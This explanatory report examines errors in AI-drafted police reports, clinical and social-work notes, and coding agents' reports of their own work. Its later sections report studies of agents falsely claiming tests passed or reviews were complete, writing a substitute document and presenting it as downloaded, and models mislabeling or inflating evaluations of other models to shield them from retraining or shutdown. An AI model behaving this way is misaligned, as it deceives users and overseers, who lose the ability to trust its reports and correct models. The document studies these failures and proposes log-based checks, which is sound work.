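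The source supports each of these sentences, so a person who checked them one by one would find nothing to correct. The driver did not produce his registration, because the officer stopped him before he could get to it. He stopped only when the officer spoke, because until then he was doing as he had been told. But the innocent explanation comes after the search, when most readers will already have decided that he was being difficult.

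Changing "toward" to "into" would turn the slant into a fabrication, because only a driver who reached into the glove compartment could have taken a weapon from it. The choice between the two words may be a guess. If the software works from audio alone, the transcript contains "Wait" but doesn't show the reach, and the model can either leave "Wait" unexplained or make up a reason for it.

Such changes can affect the outcome of a case in either direction. Calder and colleagues, writing about England and Wales, give the example of a model that adds content to a witness statement. The addition could lead prosecutors to bring a charge in a weak case they would otherwise have dropped. In a strong case, the defense might discover the addition and use it to discredit a truthful witness.

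### Error rates in clinical notes

The most detailed measurements come from medicine. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, changing the instructions or the workflow between experiments. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors labeled sentences in the note that the transcript didn't support as hallucinations, and clinically relevant transcript sentences missing from the note as omissions. An error counted as major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

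The table sets this study beside the Davis pilot and the Ontario tests. The percentages are not comparable, because each team counted something different.

| Test | What reviewers checked | Invented content | Omissions | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 notes, against transcripts | 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) | 84 invented and 286 omitted sentences |
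| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes on real visits, by the treating physician | 41 notes (11.5%) | 64 notes (18%) | 19 notes (5.3%) |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Notes from 20 products on two simulated visits | 9 of 20 products | 17 of 20 products missed mental-health details | Not graded |

The notes averaged 29 sentences, so a rate of 1.47% means about two invented sentences for every five notes. Of the hallucinations, 30% negated something clinically relevant from the consultation. These worried Asgari and colleagues most, because a later reader cannot tell which version is right. Another 43% were outright additions, 17% mixed up unrelated topics and 10% supplied a cause that nobody had given. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, which sets out the next steps for colleagues and patients.

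The paper stresses that 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. But major omissions were over three times as common per note, with roughly two for every three notes against one major hallucination for every five. The real gap could be smaller, because several omitted sentences may concern the same fact. Omissions are also harder to catch, because a doctor proofreading the draft can see an invented sentence but has to remember what was left out.

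In an earlier study that the team cites, notes written by people had on average one error and four omissions. The two best of the 18 set-ups produced about 3.4 and 2.2 omissions per note, and very few hallucinations. But when the team's own clinicians wrote notes from the transcripts, they omitted less than the model and invented slightly more. The overall averages include some set-ups that performed too badly for any sensible company to sell. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product drafts clinical notes.

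The Davis pilot is closer to ordinary practice. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians who had volunteered used a scribe for 7,545 visits and rated 356 of the drafts, usually within hours. The most serious errors included a false statement that the patient had diabetes and incorrect instructions to start aspirin for ankle pain and to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. The physicians rated the drafts from memory, so they could not count anything that both they and the software had missed, and they may have found fewer errors than reviewers with a transcript would have.

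Ontario's purchasing agency gave every bidding company the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes. The auditor later examined the reviewers' comments on the 20 approved products. Notes from 12 of them named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine products invented content, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests, and six missed details about the patient's mental health in both tests. The comments do not show whether the wrong drugs came from the speech recognition or from the drafting.

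Two visits per product are too few to establish an error rate, and nobody gave the same recordings to human note-takers. The tests are also getting old, since they took place before Ontario recommended the products to doctors in 2024, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). But the companies produced their notes offline. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor points out that a company could have run a recording several times and sent in the best result. Even under those conditions, all 20 products made at least one kind of error.

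Narrower tasks produce fewer errors, and in different proportions. The scribe that missed the prawn allergy filled in 2,160 items of medication history from video and sound, and 46 (2%) differed from a person's version. Of these, 36 were wrong entries and ten were omissions, perhaps because a form with a box for each item makes it harder to leave something out.

In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, reviewers scored 18 AI notes and 18 clinicians' notes on the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher overall (37.1 out of 40, against 34.6) and were clearly more thorough, but the clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy (4.83 out of 5, against 4.67). Eighteen pairs is too few to settle the matter, but the result fits the other evidence that a draft can be fuller and better organized than a busy doctor's note and still contain more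 errors.

Reported error rates for AI notes vary too widely for one figure to represent them. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which had analyzed the risk to patients.

### Social-work records

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied AI transcription tools at 17 UK local authorities. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026), which describes the findings for the institute, reports that social workers had caught errors ranging from "gibberish" around names to false reports of suicidal thoughts. One social worker, quoted by Social Work Today, said the tool had indicated suicidal ideation although the client had never talked about it. Other professionals use social workers' records to decide who receives care, so the error could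 have influenced decisions about the person for years if it had stayed in the file.

The institute did not measure how often such errors occur. Most of the social workers in its small sample were enthusiastic, because the tools gave them more time with the people in their care. Parker accepts that the drafts might be as good as an overworked social worker's own notes, or better. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the report's warning of "new mechanisms for people's experiences to be misrepresented." Parker thinks a slight but persistent gender bias might be harder for a social worker to spot than a plain mistake.

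In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested whether models summarize the same needs differently for men and women. Rickman took descriptions of 617 older people's needs, written by social workers in one London authority, and made a second version of each that changed only the person's gender. Four models then summarized both versions. Since the facts were otherwise identical, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

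Google's Gemma showed the largest differences. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one summary, a man went into the hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19." The summary of the same case with a woman's name replaced these illnesses with "subsequent health complications." In another pair, the summaries described the man as having no care package and poor mobility, and the woman as independent "despite her limitations."

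Some of these differences are omissions and some are framing, but hardly any are fabrications. Rickman searched all the summaries for diagnoses missing from the originals and found 18, out of about 1.6 million opportunities to invent one. Gemma would have scored very well on a test for hallucinations alone. A social worker checking any single summary would not have thought it biased, because the pattern appears only across many summaries. The study did not test whether the wording changes how much care people receive, but a manager who reads that a client manages well despite her limitations may reasonably give her lower priority.

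Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on the themes and words Rickman counted. Both are small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current products. But they show that this kind of bias depends on the model and that a buyer can test for it.

### Model, settings and vendor

The two models in Rickman's study summarized the same material, so the difference between their summaries is a clear case of model error. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* similarly reports that different models wrote different notes from the same instructions. An institution can choose another model, but it has to repeat its tests whenever the vendor replaces the model in its product.

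Other errors come from the settings, above all from the prompt, the written instructions that the software sends to the model with the transcript. Asgari and colleagues rewrote the prompt while keeping the model and the consultations the same. An early version included a warning that every decision was "life or death" and had to be completely accurate. The 25 notes GPT-4 wrote from this prompt had four major hallucinations and 24 major omissions. A later version replaced the warning with more specific directions to preserve quantities, include every important negative that the clinician had elicited, and mark a problem's status as unknown if the transcript did not mention it. Major hallucinations fell to one and major omissions to ten.

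Another change was to have the model first extract a list of facts from the transcript and then write the note from that list. Major hallucinations rose to 25 and major omissions to 47, even though this method sounds more careful. In a third series, which produced notes with fixed fields for electronic records, better instructions cut major omissions from 61 to none. With 25 notes per version, small differences could be chance, but these are large. An institution that changes a template on a hunch may make its drafts worse, and it won't know unless somebody compares the new drafts with their sources.

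Institutions usually choose the product, the template and the optional features, but they don't control every setting. A data scientist interviewed for RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, a podcast on police software, said that vendors write their own background prompts, may train the model further on police data, and treat this work as their "secret sauce." In social work, local document formats and expectations about length and detail affect how much work the tools save (CASCAIDr, 2026). These formats and expectations also affect the content, since a shorter summary has to leave more out.

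An institution can invite errors when it chooses which system to buy. Under Ontario's purchasing rules, accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of a bidder's score and a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A company could score zero on accuracy and still win approval. Some police departments have turned off tools that indicate which reports AI had written, according to Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025). This makes errors harder to trace and count, though it does not put them in the drafts.

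A default setting can also help keep slanted wording out of a draft. Before generating a draft, an officer using Axon's system enters the type of incident and the severity of the charge. Kulkarni and colleagues write that the company deliberately keeps these entries from influencing the draft, so that it reflects the transcript and avoids conclusions about the suspect. If the model received the words "felony assault," it might well use verbs that fit that charge.

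The vendor's interests could be a third cause. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that a company selling both police equipment and report-writing software has a motive to shade how reports describe its equipment. Axon sells Tasers, drones, body cameras and license plate readers as well as Draft One, its report-writing software. Motorola Solutions sells a similar range and its own report-writing product. Police reports influence what courts, journalists and city councils think of these devices. In Stanley's view, the company also has the means to shade the reports, because it controls the model and the prompt, which outsiders cannot inspect.

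Suppose a Taser fails and the officer then wrestles a man to the ground. A draft could read "I deployed my Taser and then took him to the ground," which is accurate but omits the failure. An instruction to describe equipment only by what the officer did with it would produce that sentence every time. The man would lose a fact that might help explain why the struggle went on, and the company would avoid a written record of the malfunction.

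Stanley's closest precedent is advice given to human report writers. Vigilant Solutions, which sold license plate readers, recommended in a training slideshow that officers leave the equipment out of their reports where they could. The slideshow was among documents the ACLU obtained through a lawsuit. Motorola bought the company in 2019. Stanley also cites Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests.

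Stanley argues from incentives and does not offer a documented case. He writes that he doubts any of these companies is doing it yet. The Vigilant slideshow is good evidence that a vendor may want its product kept out of reports, but it is no evidence that anyone has written such an instruction into a prompt. A company caught doing so would risk losing its contracts and invite challenges to every case that used its software. Still, the officer who reviews the draft would be a weak safeguard, because few officers would object if a report left out the brand of camera that read a license plate.

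The three causes are difficult to separate once a report is in the file. EFF found that with Draft One, no record shows whether the officer or the AI introduced an error, let alone whether an AI error came from the model or its instructions. A police department could learn more from a controlled test that uses Rickman's method, running the same transcripts twice and changing only which company made the Taser that failed or the camera that read the plate. If the drafts consistently described one company's equipment more favorably, the department would have evidence of bias in the product, but it would still need to see the prompt to learn whether anyone intended it.

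## Recording work done by AI agents

To check a police draft, someone has to go back to the recording and work out what happened. An AI agent's work is easier to check because it has an action log. An agent acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to the surrounding software to read or change a file, run a command or fetch a web page. The software carries out each request and logs it, usually with the result.

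### Plan, log and report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the three records that a session of agent work leaves behind. Fixing a small bug might produce these:

- The *stated plan* is what the agent writes before it acts: "I'll find the function that rounds prices, correct it and run the tests."
- The *action log* lists the tool calls. The agent opened four files, changed one and ran one command.
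- The *final report* is the agent's self-report: "Fixed the rounding error. All tests pass."

The agent writes the plan and the final report but not the log, so it can write "all tests pass" in the report when the log contains no test run. A reader can check the plan and the report against the log, provided the agent cannot alter it. Few surgeons' notes or police reports come with such a detailed record.

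The log has gaps too. It does not record the agent's reasons, and if the agent asks to see only the last line of a result, the log may contain only that line. The log also includes text that the agent wrote, such as the contents of new files. Such an entry proves that the agent created the file, but not that its contents are true.

### How much the final report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and about 83% of the sessions come from one product, Anthropic's Claude Code. A language model split each final report into separate claims. Simple rules, and a model where the rules failed, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. The study defines omission as the share of actions that no claim matched:

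Omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim / all actions in the log)

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, reports omitted an average of 90.6% of actions.

Any summary has to leave most actions out, so this score does not mean that agents conceal nine-tenths of what they do. Engineers don't want to read that the agent opened 31 files and searched for the same function name six times. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Because a claim can match only one action, even an excellent four-claim report on 59 actions scores at least 0.93.

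For an official record, it matters whether the report leaves out something material, but this measure gives opening a file the same weight as deleting a folder. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 1,148 actions that looked irreversible, such as deleting a folder with everything in it. They do not separately report how many of these the agents mentioned, a figure that would be more useful to an institution than the overall average.

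They also measured *recoverability*. A language model read only the final report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. They scored this list against the log with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the list contains wrong entries or misses right ones. The mean was 0.202, so the lists matched the logs poorly. Short reports almost guarantee a low score here as well, since the model was told not to add actions merely because they were likely.

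Reports were about equally sparse whether the work had gone well or badly. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A reader therefore cannot treat a sparse report as a warning sign, because nearly all reports are sparse.

### Drift toward the plan

Agents dropped an average of 27.7% of the steps they had planned. That is often sensible, since an agent that finds the bug somewhere unexpected ought to change course. The final report should then describe the new course. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether it did with an index they call repair:

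Repair = C(report, plan) − C(report, log)

C is the share of the report's sequence of action types that also appears, in the same order, in the other record. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run a test. It reads the file, changes it twice and stops, but its report describes reading, changing and testing. All three reported steps match the plan and two of the three match the log, so repair is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive number means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

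The index had a median of zero across 2,327 sessions, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the index rose as the agent's actions moved away from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55, and in the sessions where the actions had moved furthest, reports tended to resemble the plan more than the log.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, a report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log, so the index cannot be positive. But the definitions don't force it to be positive when the plan and log differ, and the relationship barely changed when the analysis allowed for the length of each record. A typical report contains only four claims, so the index is too coarse to judge a single session. The pattern does suggest that readers need the log most when the agent has departed from its plan.

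The study does not show that agents mean to mislead anyone, and it acknowledges this. It proposes that training may favor a coherent story, or that the model may build its summary around the plan. The plan is usually still in the text the model is working from, and a report that follows it will read smoothly.

### Files the agent never opened

A report that omits the fact that work is unfinished can do much more harm than one that omits routine steps. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test that measures how often agents fail to report that their work is unfinished. In each of its five tasks, an agent must review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. The collections include 100 files of code from a billing service, 240 mathematical proofs and, in the largest, 519 documents about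 a software team's unfinished work.

Nothing in these tasks is broken or missing, and every collection is small enough for the models to read in full. The instructions ask the agent to say how it scoped its review. Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models up to 20 times on each task, for 1,140 runs in total. They tested the eight commercial models in the software that the companies sell to developers.

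The team counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else in the collection. By this generous standard, agents still left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. A separate model then compared each brief with the list of untouched files. Of the 774 incomplete reviews:

- 409 (52.8%) falsely claimed to be complete;
- 213 (27.5%) did not mention the gap;
- 152 (19.6%) disclosed it.

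The first two groups make up the 80.4% that Smyth and colleagues call misleading. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Across all runs, including those with complete reviews, about 55% ended in a misleading brief.

Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of any model, but it misled the reader in another 65.9% by not mentioning that the review was incomplete. A buyer who tested only for false statements would have missed these omissions.

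To find out whether the gaps mattered, the team had planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a backup job that reported success while failing. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most, 76.8%, but their reports were still better because the reader knew that somebody had to look at the rest.

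The 32.4% also shows that a model can open a file without checking it. When the team gave a model a single proof with a faulty step, some runs restated the step correctly and approved the proof. Some of the resulting reports said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. Like the clinical drafts with "no masses found," they described what a document of that kind normally contains.

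These rates apply to long, tedious reviews, not to agent work in general, though those are the reviews people most want to hand over. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the problem. They also tuned the tasks mostly against Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse.

By design, the benchmark counts a report as an overclaim if the agent's own transcript contradicts it, whether the model miscounted, lost track or was trying to look thorough.

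### False claims in everyday sessions

The best estimate of how often agents report ordinary work unfaithfully comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took one report from each session in a random sample of SWE-chat sessions and compared 435 reports with the records of the preceding work. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was contradicted or not supported by the records, and 100 had two or more such claims.

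A claim was not judged unfaithful just because it lacked a test or because the records could not settle it, so the true share could be somewhat higher. On the other hand, the 37% includes small mistakes as well as serious ones. The developers in SWE-chat had chosen to publish their sessions, so the figure may not hold inside companies. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the same collection, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

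To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues analyzed a separate set of 339 claims that agents conceded were false after users challenged them.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent created four to-do files and reported that the total had gone from six to 14, when it was ten |
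| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent named one audio component as the cause of silent playback without ruling out the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as live and healthy, but the health check was for the previous version |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. They cover only mistakes that a user noticed. People soon notice when a feature doesn't work, but they may never discover that the explanation for a successful repair was wrong. Overstated success could therefore make up a smaller share of all false claims than of the ones users noticed.

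Many of these reports combined a false claim with real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes correctly, and 225 tests had passed. But the user wanted the result added to a particular *pull request* (a proposal to merge changes into a project) in a different repository, and the agent had not added it. Anyone who checked only the test results would have accepted the report.

In another session, an agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program. The plug-in loaded in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally. When the user tried it, it hung. The test result was correct, but the agent's claim was about the real program, which the test did not cover.

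Agents sometimes report work for which their logs contain no evidence. One claim that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand was "All tests pass," from a session in which the agent had searched through the test files but never run them. Another agent reported creating a pull request when its log showed only that it had looked at existing material. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that the agent may have believed it had reached the state it described, and they do not treat such claims as actions invented from nowhere.

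When a user did object, Yang and colleagues found that settling the matter took a median of three further user messages and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. These errors do less harm because somebody caught them. The effects are harder to measure when the next person or agent builds on the false statement.

### When something blocks the task

An agent may also have to report that it could not do the job. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave eleven models 200 tasks with an obstacle in the way. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The name comes from research on employees who hide bad news from their bosses, but the definition does not require a motive:

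Φ(report, goal) > Φ(actions, goal)

Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so "upward deception" occurs whenever the report presents the task as a success but the actions show that it failed.

Some agents had to answer a question from a file, but the tool for reading it was broken. On average, they answered without mentioning the problem 62.5% of the time. When the file opened but lacked the needed information, they did so 76.4% of the time. Other agents found a readable file with a similar name beside the unreadable one. They used it without telling the user 53.6% of the time.

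The most troubling results came from tasks that began with a download. When the document did not exist online, agents failed to report this in 60.7% of cases, and in 45.0% they wrote a document themselves and saved it as if it were the one requested. Some agents then analyzed the document they had written. A reader who compared such an analysis with its apparent source would find that the two matched, because the agent had written both. Only the log would show that the agent had not downloaded the file.

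These models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 already did much better on this last task. It also created files but labeled them as synthetic, so its rate of undisclosed fabrication was zero. OpenAI had trained it on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. That training does not seem to have solved the wider problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of the file reviews they left incomplete, where the work was possible but tedious.

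Guo and colleagues found that how people set the task greatly affected how often failures went unreported. Many questions required an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list. When the team removed this requirement for three models, unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95.0% to 72.5% and from 87.5% to 52.5%. A model is less likely to answer "I could not read the file" when the form has no place for it, much as a clinical scribe is more likely to write something under "Allergies" when the form has an empty heading for it.

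Telling the same three models not to guess and to report problems also helped, but they still concealed between 25% and 50% of failures. At ICML, Guo and colleagues added results for a tool that an agent could use to report failure. When the file reader was broken, the tool reduced unreported failures from 92.5% to 25.0%. When the file did not contain the answer, it reduced them only from 90.0% to 67.5%, perhaps because the agent received no error message.

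The study bears more directly on intent than the others do, because some logs show that the agent had received the unfavorable result before it answered. In one case, a search for a drug dose returned "Dose found: None," and the agent then gave the user a specific dose. This is hard to call a simple misreading, but it does not show that the model was trying to deceive the user. The model may have been producing the kind of answer that the task seemed to call for.

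Training is a plausible cause of false claims of success. If the people or software grading a model see mainly its final answer, a convincing claim of success may earn the same reward as success. Smyth and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported, so nothing taught it the difference between finishing a task and saying it had. Neither study tested these explanations. If either is right, the model has learned the wrong habit and needs different training or better tools, and blaming it for lying will not help.

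### Passing on another agent's account

On large jobs, a coordinating agent often divides the work among *subagents*, each of which does its part and returns a short summary. The coordinator then writes the report that a person reads. That report is partly a third-party report, but it is based on the subagents' self-reports.

Suppose a coordinator gives four subagents 60 files each. One reads only 40 but replies that it has reviewed its files, and the coordinator writes, "All 240 files reviewed." This matches the reports the coordinator received, but it is false. The coordinator's log also appears to support the claim because it contains the subagent's message, so someone has to open the subagent's log to find the error.

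Smyth and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic describes the model's behavior and admits that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them." The quoted statement does not specify how often this happens.

A coordinator can also leave a subagent's doubts out of its report. In the case of the silent audio, a subagent had said that a component *might* not be receiving sound. The coordinator told the user that the component carried no audio data and that this caused the silence. A clinical note can similarly record a conditional instruction without its condition.

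OverclaimBench includes a controlled experiment on delegation. In 1,200 runs, six models did the same five reviews and were told either to use subagents or to work alone.

| | Working alone | Using subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |

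Subagents improved the work. Far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. But when a gap remained, the coordinator was even less likely to disclose it. This may be partly because the reviews that stayed incomplete despite the extra help were harder.

The experiment did not trace where each false statement began. A subagent may have overstated its work, or it may have mentioned a gap that the coordinator then left out. The experiment therefore shows that a final report can still contain false statements when the work is delegated, but not how often coordinators repeat subagents' false claims. To measure that, researchers would have to compare each subagent's log, its message to the coordinator and the coordinator's report.

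### Models that shade reports about other models

Some experiments from 2026 suggest that a model can slant its account of another system, even though it has no license or pension to protect. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published on Anthropic's research blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to label how another model had behaved. Such a label is a very short third-party report, and developers use labels like these to choose training data and decide which transcripts a person should read.

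The team used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some refusals concerned mass surveillance, and others experiments meant to cause distress to AI systems. The labeling model had to decide whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions. Sonnet had not, so the correct label was "non-compliant."

When the prompt said that developers would use transcripts labeled "non-compliant" to train future models out of such behavior, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the prompt said they would use transcripts labeled "compliant" this way instead, the error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct answer were the same throughout, so the stated consequence must have changed the labels.

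This is better evidence of intent than anything in the studies of self-reports. Some of the models' written reasoning also described the refusal as non-compliant, then gave the effect on training as the reason for choosing the other label. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, but here it agrees with the experiment. A label chosen to mislead is falsification by the definition used for police officers and surgeons.

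The results do not show that Claude models are generally less reliable than others. GPT-5.5 mislabeled 11.1% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%, but Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. They did not look equally hard for issues that might sway the other models.

When the prompt spelled out that even an ethical refusal counted as non-compliant, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7%. This was mostly because it declined to give a usable label, which leaves an inconvenient empty field but doesn't misinform anyone. With the original wording and an explicit option to decline, the Claude models usually declined, but they still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of cases.

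Lynch and colleagues also had models conduct a simulated audit of another model and write a report that ended with a label. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 accurately described the other model's refusal and then labeled it "compliant." Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs when the correct one would have led to retraining against the refusal, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in seven of ten. When the consequence was reversed, three models gave no wrong labels in a total of 30 runs. An institution that acted only on the label in such a report would make the wrong decision despite having an accurate account on file.

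*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, also presented at ICML 2026, reports that all eight models tested sometimes acted to protect another model without being told to, for example by introducing errors into their answers. Fortune (2026) reports that, in scenarios set at a fictional company, models assigned to evaluate another model as a "critic agent" inflated their reviews. A manager agent might therefore give an inaccurate assessment if it expects a poor score to lead to the other model's shutdown.

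Nobody knows why the models behave this way. A later article in Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion of "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents," and mentions that models may be copying patterns in human writing. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication of the study, notes that some models, particularly Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, sometimes openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical.

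This evidence is much more limited than the evidence on self-reports, where researchers have compared thousands of real reports with logs. The work on AI reports about other AI systems consists mainly of staged, high-stakes scenarios, and the labeling experiment used 18 selected transcripts. None of these studies had a second model write up ordinary sessions from their logs and then measured whether its accounts were more accurate than the agents' own. An institution could reasonably switch to third-party reports, but it does not yet have data showing that they are more accurate.

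### Choosing the writer, the log and the evidence

Ordinary software may be safer than a language model for recording routine facts. It can count the files an agent opened, list the ones it changed and copy the result of the last test run directly from the log. Smyth and colleagues measured coverage this way. If the software had put "212 of 240 files opened" at the top of each brief, a reader would have known about the gap whatever the agent wrote underneath.

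The agent is still useful for explaining why it changed course, what it tried and what it thinks remains to be done, but these explanations should be labeled as its own account. Where an error would have serious consequences, a second model can also write an account from the log. It should do this before it sees the agent's summary, which it may otherwise just repeat, and it should be able to answer "cannot tell." The labeling experiment is a good reason not to tell the second model how its account will affect the other agent. Using a second model from a different developer may also help, though nobody has shown how much.

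Whoever writes the account needs the log that the software captured, not a list that the agent compiled from memory. The log has to include the subagents' actions. Smyth and colleagues had to collect these separately because products store them in different places, so a buyer should find out where a product keeps them before relying on it. The log should also preserve full results and identify the version of each file. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that kept only the lines of a code checker's output that said how many files it had checked, and reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error, which the lines the agent kept could not have shown.

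A report that cited an action for every sentence would be nearly as long as the log. Citations are most useful for statements that somebody will act on, especially statements that the work is finished, safe or correct. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish claims about actions, which can cite the action itself, from claims about outcomes, which have to cite whatever verified the outcome. For example, "I changed the rounding function" should cite the edit, and "prices now round correctly" should cite a test that ran after the edit.

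| Statement in the account | What it should cite | What a reader may still need to ask |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | The test command, its full result and the version tested | Do the tests cover this change? |
| "The fix is live" | A check of the running system that shows its version | Does the fix work under real conditions? |
| "I reviewed every file" | The number opened, including by subagents, against the number assigned | How much of each file did the agent read? |
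| "I did not change the settings" | A search of the complete log for changes to them | Could another command have changed them indirectly? |
| "This was the cause" | An observation that rules out the likely alternatives | Did anyone reproduce the problem? |

The report also needs a place to record failure. If the agent has to return a number, a choice or a completed form, the format should accept "not done" and ask for the reason. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this small change could prevent many, but not all, false answers.

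Such rules can lead an agent to leave out too much. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding reports only for containing no false claims would favor omission, since the easiest way to avoid a false statement is to say less. The agent that tested the plug-in had made real progress and should have included it in its report, for example by stating that the plug-in loaded with a stand-in but that nobody had yet tried it in the real program.

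## Checking a record against its source

A full check compares the record against the source to find fabrications, and the source against the record to find omissions. It has four steps.

1. Before reading the record, list the events that the source shows, and mark the material ones, meaning those that could change what a reader decides.
2. Split the record into single claims, each of which can be right or wrong on its own.
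3. Find the part of the source that bears on each claim, and mark the claim supported, contradicted or unsupported.
4. Look in the record for each event on the list, and mark it present or missing.

The list comes first because a reviewer who has just read a smooth account may search the source only for what the account contains. In step 3, an "unsupported" statement may still be true.

Another person's note is a poor substitute for the source when checking a record. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinicians' notes from two public research collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 material differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The standard was strict, since a concise note can properly leave out much of what people said.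 Still, a hospital that scored AI drafts against notes like these would mark some correct drafts wrong.

### Scoring a draft of the traffic stop

Two rates summarize the result of a check:

Support rate = supported claims / all claims in the record

Omission rate = material events missing from the record / material events in the source

Here is a fourth draft of the invented traffic stop:

> At 9:14 p.m. I stopped a gray sedan for a broken taillight. I asked the driver for his license and registration, and he gave me his license. He reached toward the glove compartment, and when I said "Wait," he stopped before touching it. He agreed to a search of the car. I searched it and found nothing illegal. I gave him a written warning, and he left at 9:31 p.m.

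It contains ten claims. The middle column gives the number of the matching fact in the source.

| Claim | Source fact | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The officer stopped a gray sedan at 9:14 p.m. | 1 | Supported |
| The reason was a broken taillight | 1 | Supported |
| The officer asked for license and registration | 4 | Supported |
| The driver handed over his license | 5 | Supported |
| He reached toward the glove compartment | 8 | Supported |
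| He stopped before touching it when the officer said "Wait" | 8 | Supported |
| He agreed to a search | 9 | Contradicted |
| The officer searched the car and found nothing illegal | 10 | Supported |
| The officer gave him a written warning | 11 | Supported |
| He left at 9:31 p.m. | 12 | Supported |

Nine of the draft's ten claims are supported, so the support rate is 90%. The draft covers seven of the twelve facts in the source but only two of the four material ones, so the omission rate for material facts is 50%. The two missing material facts are the driver's objection to the search and the officer's instruction to get the registration. The objection counts against the draft twice, because the draft omits it and says instead that the driver consented.

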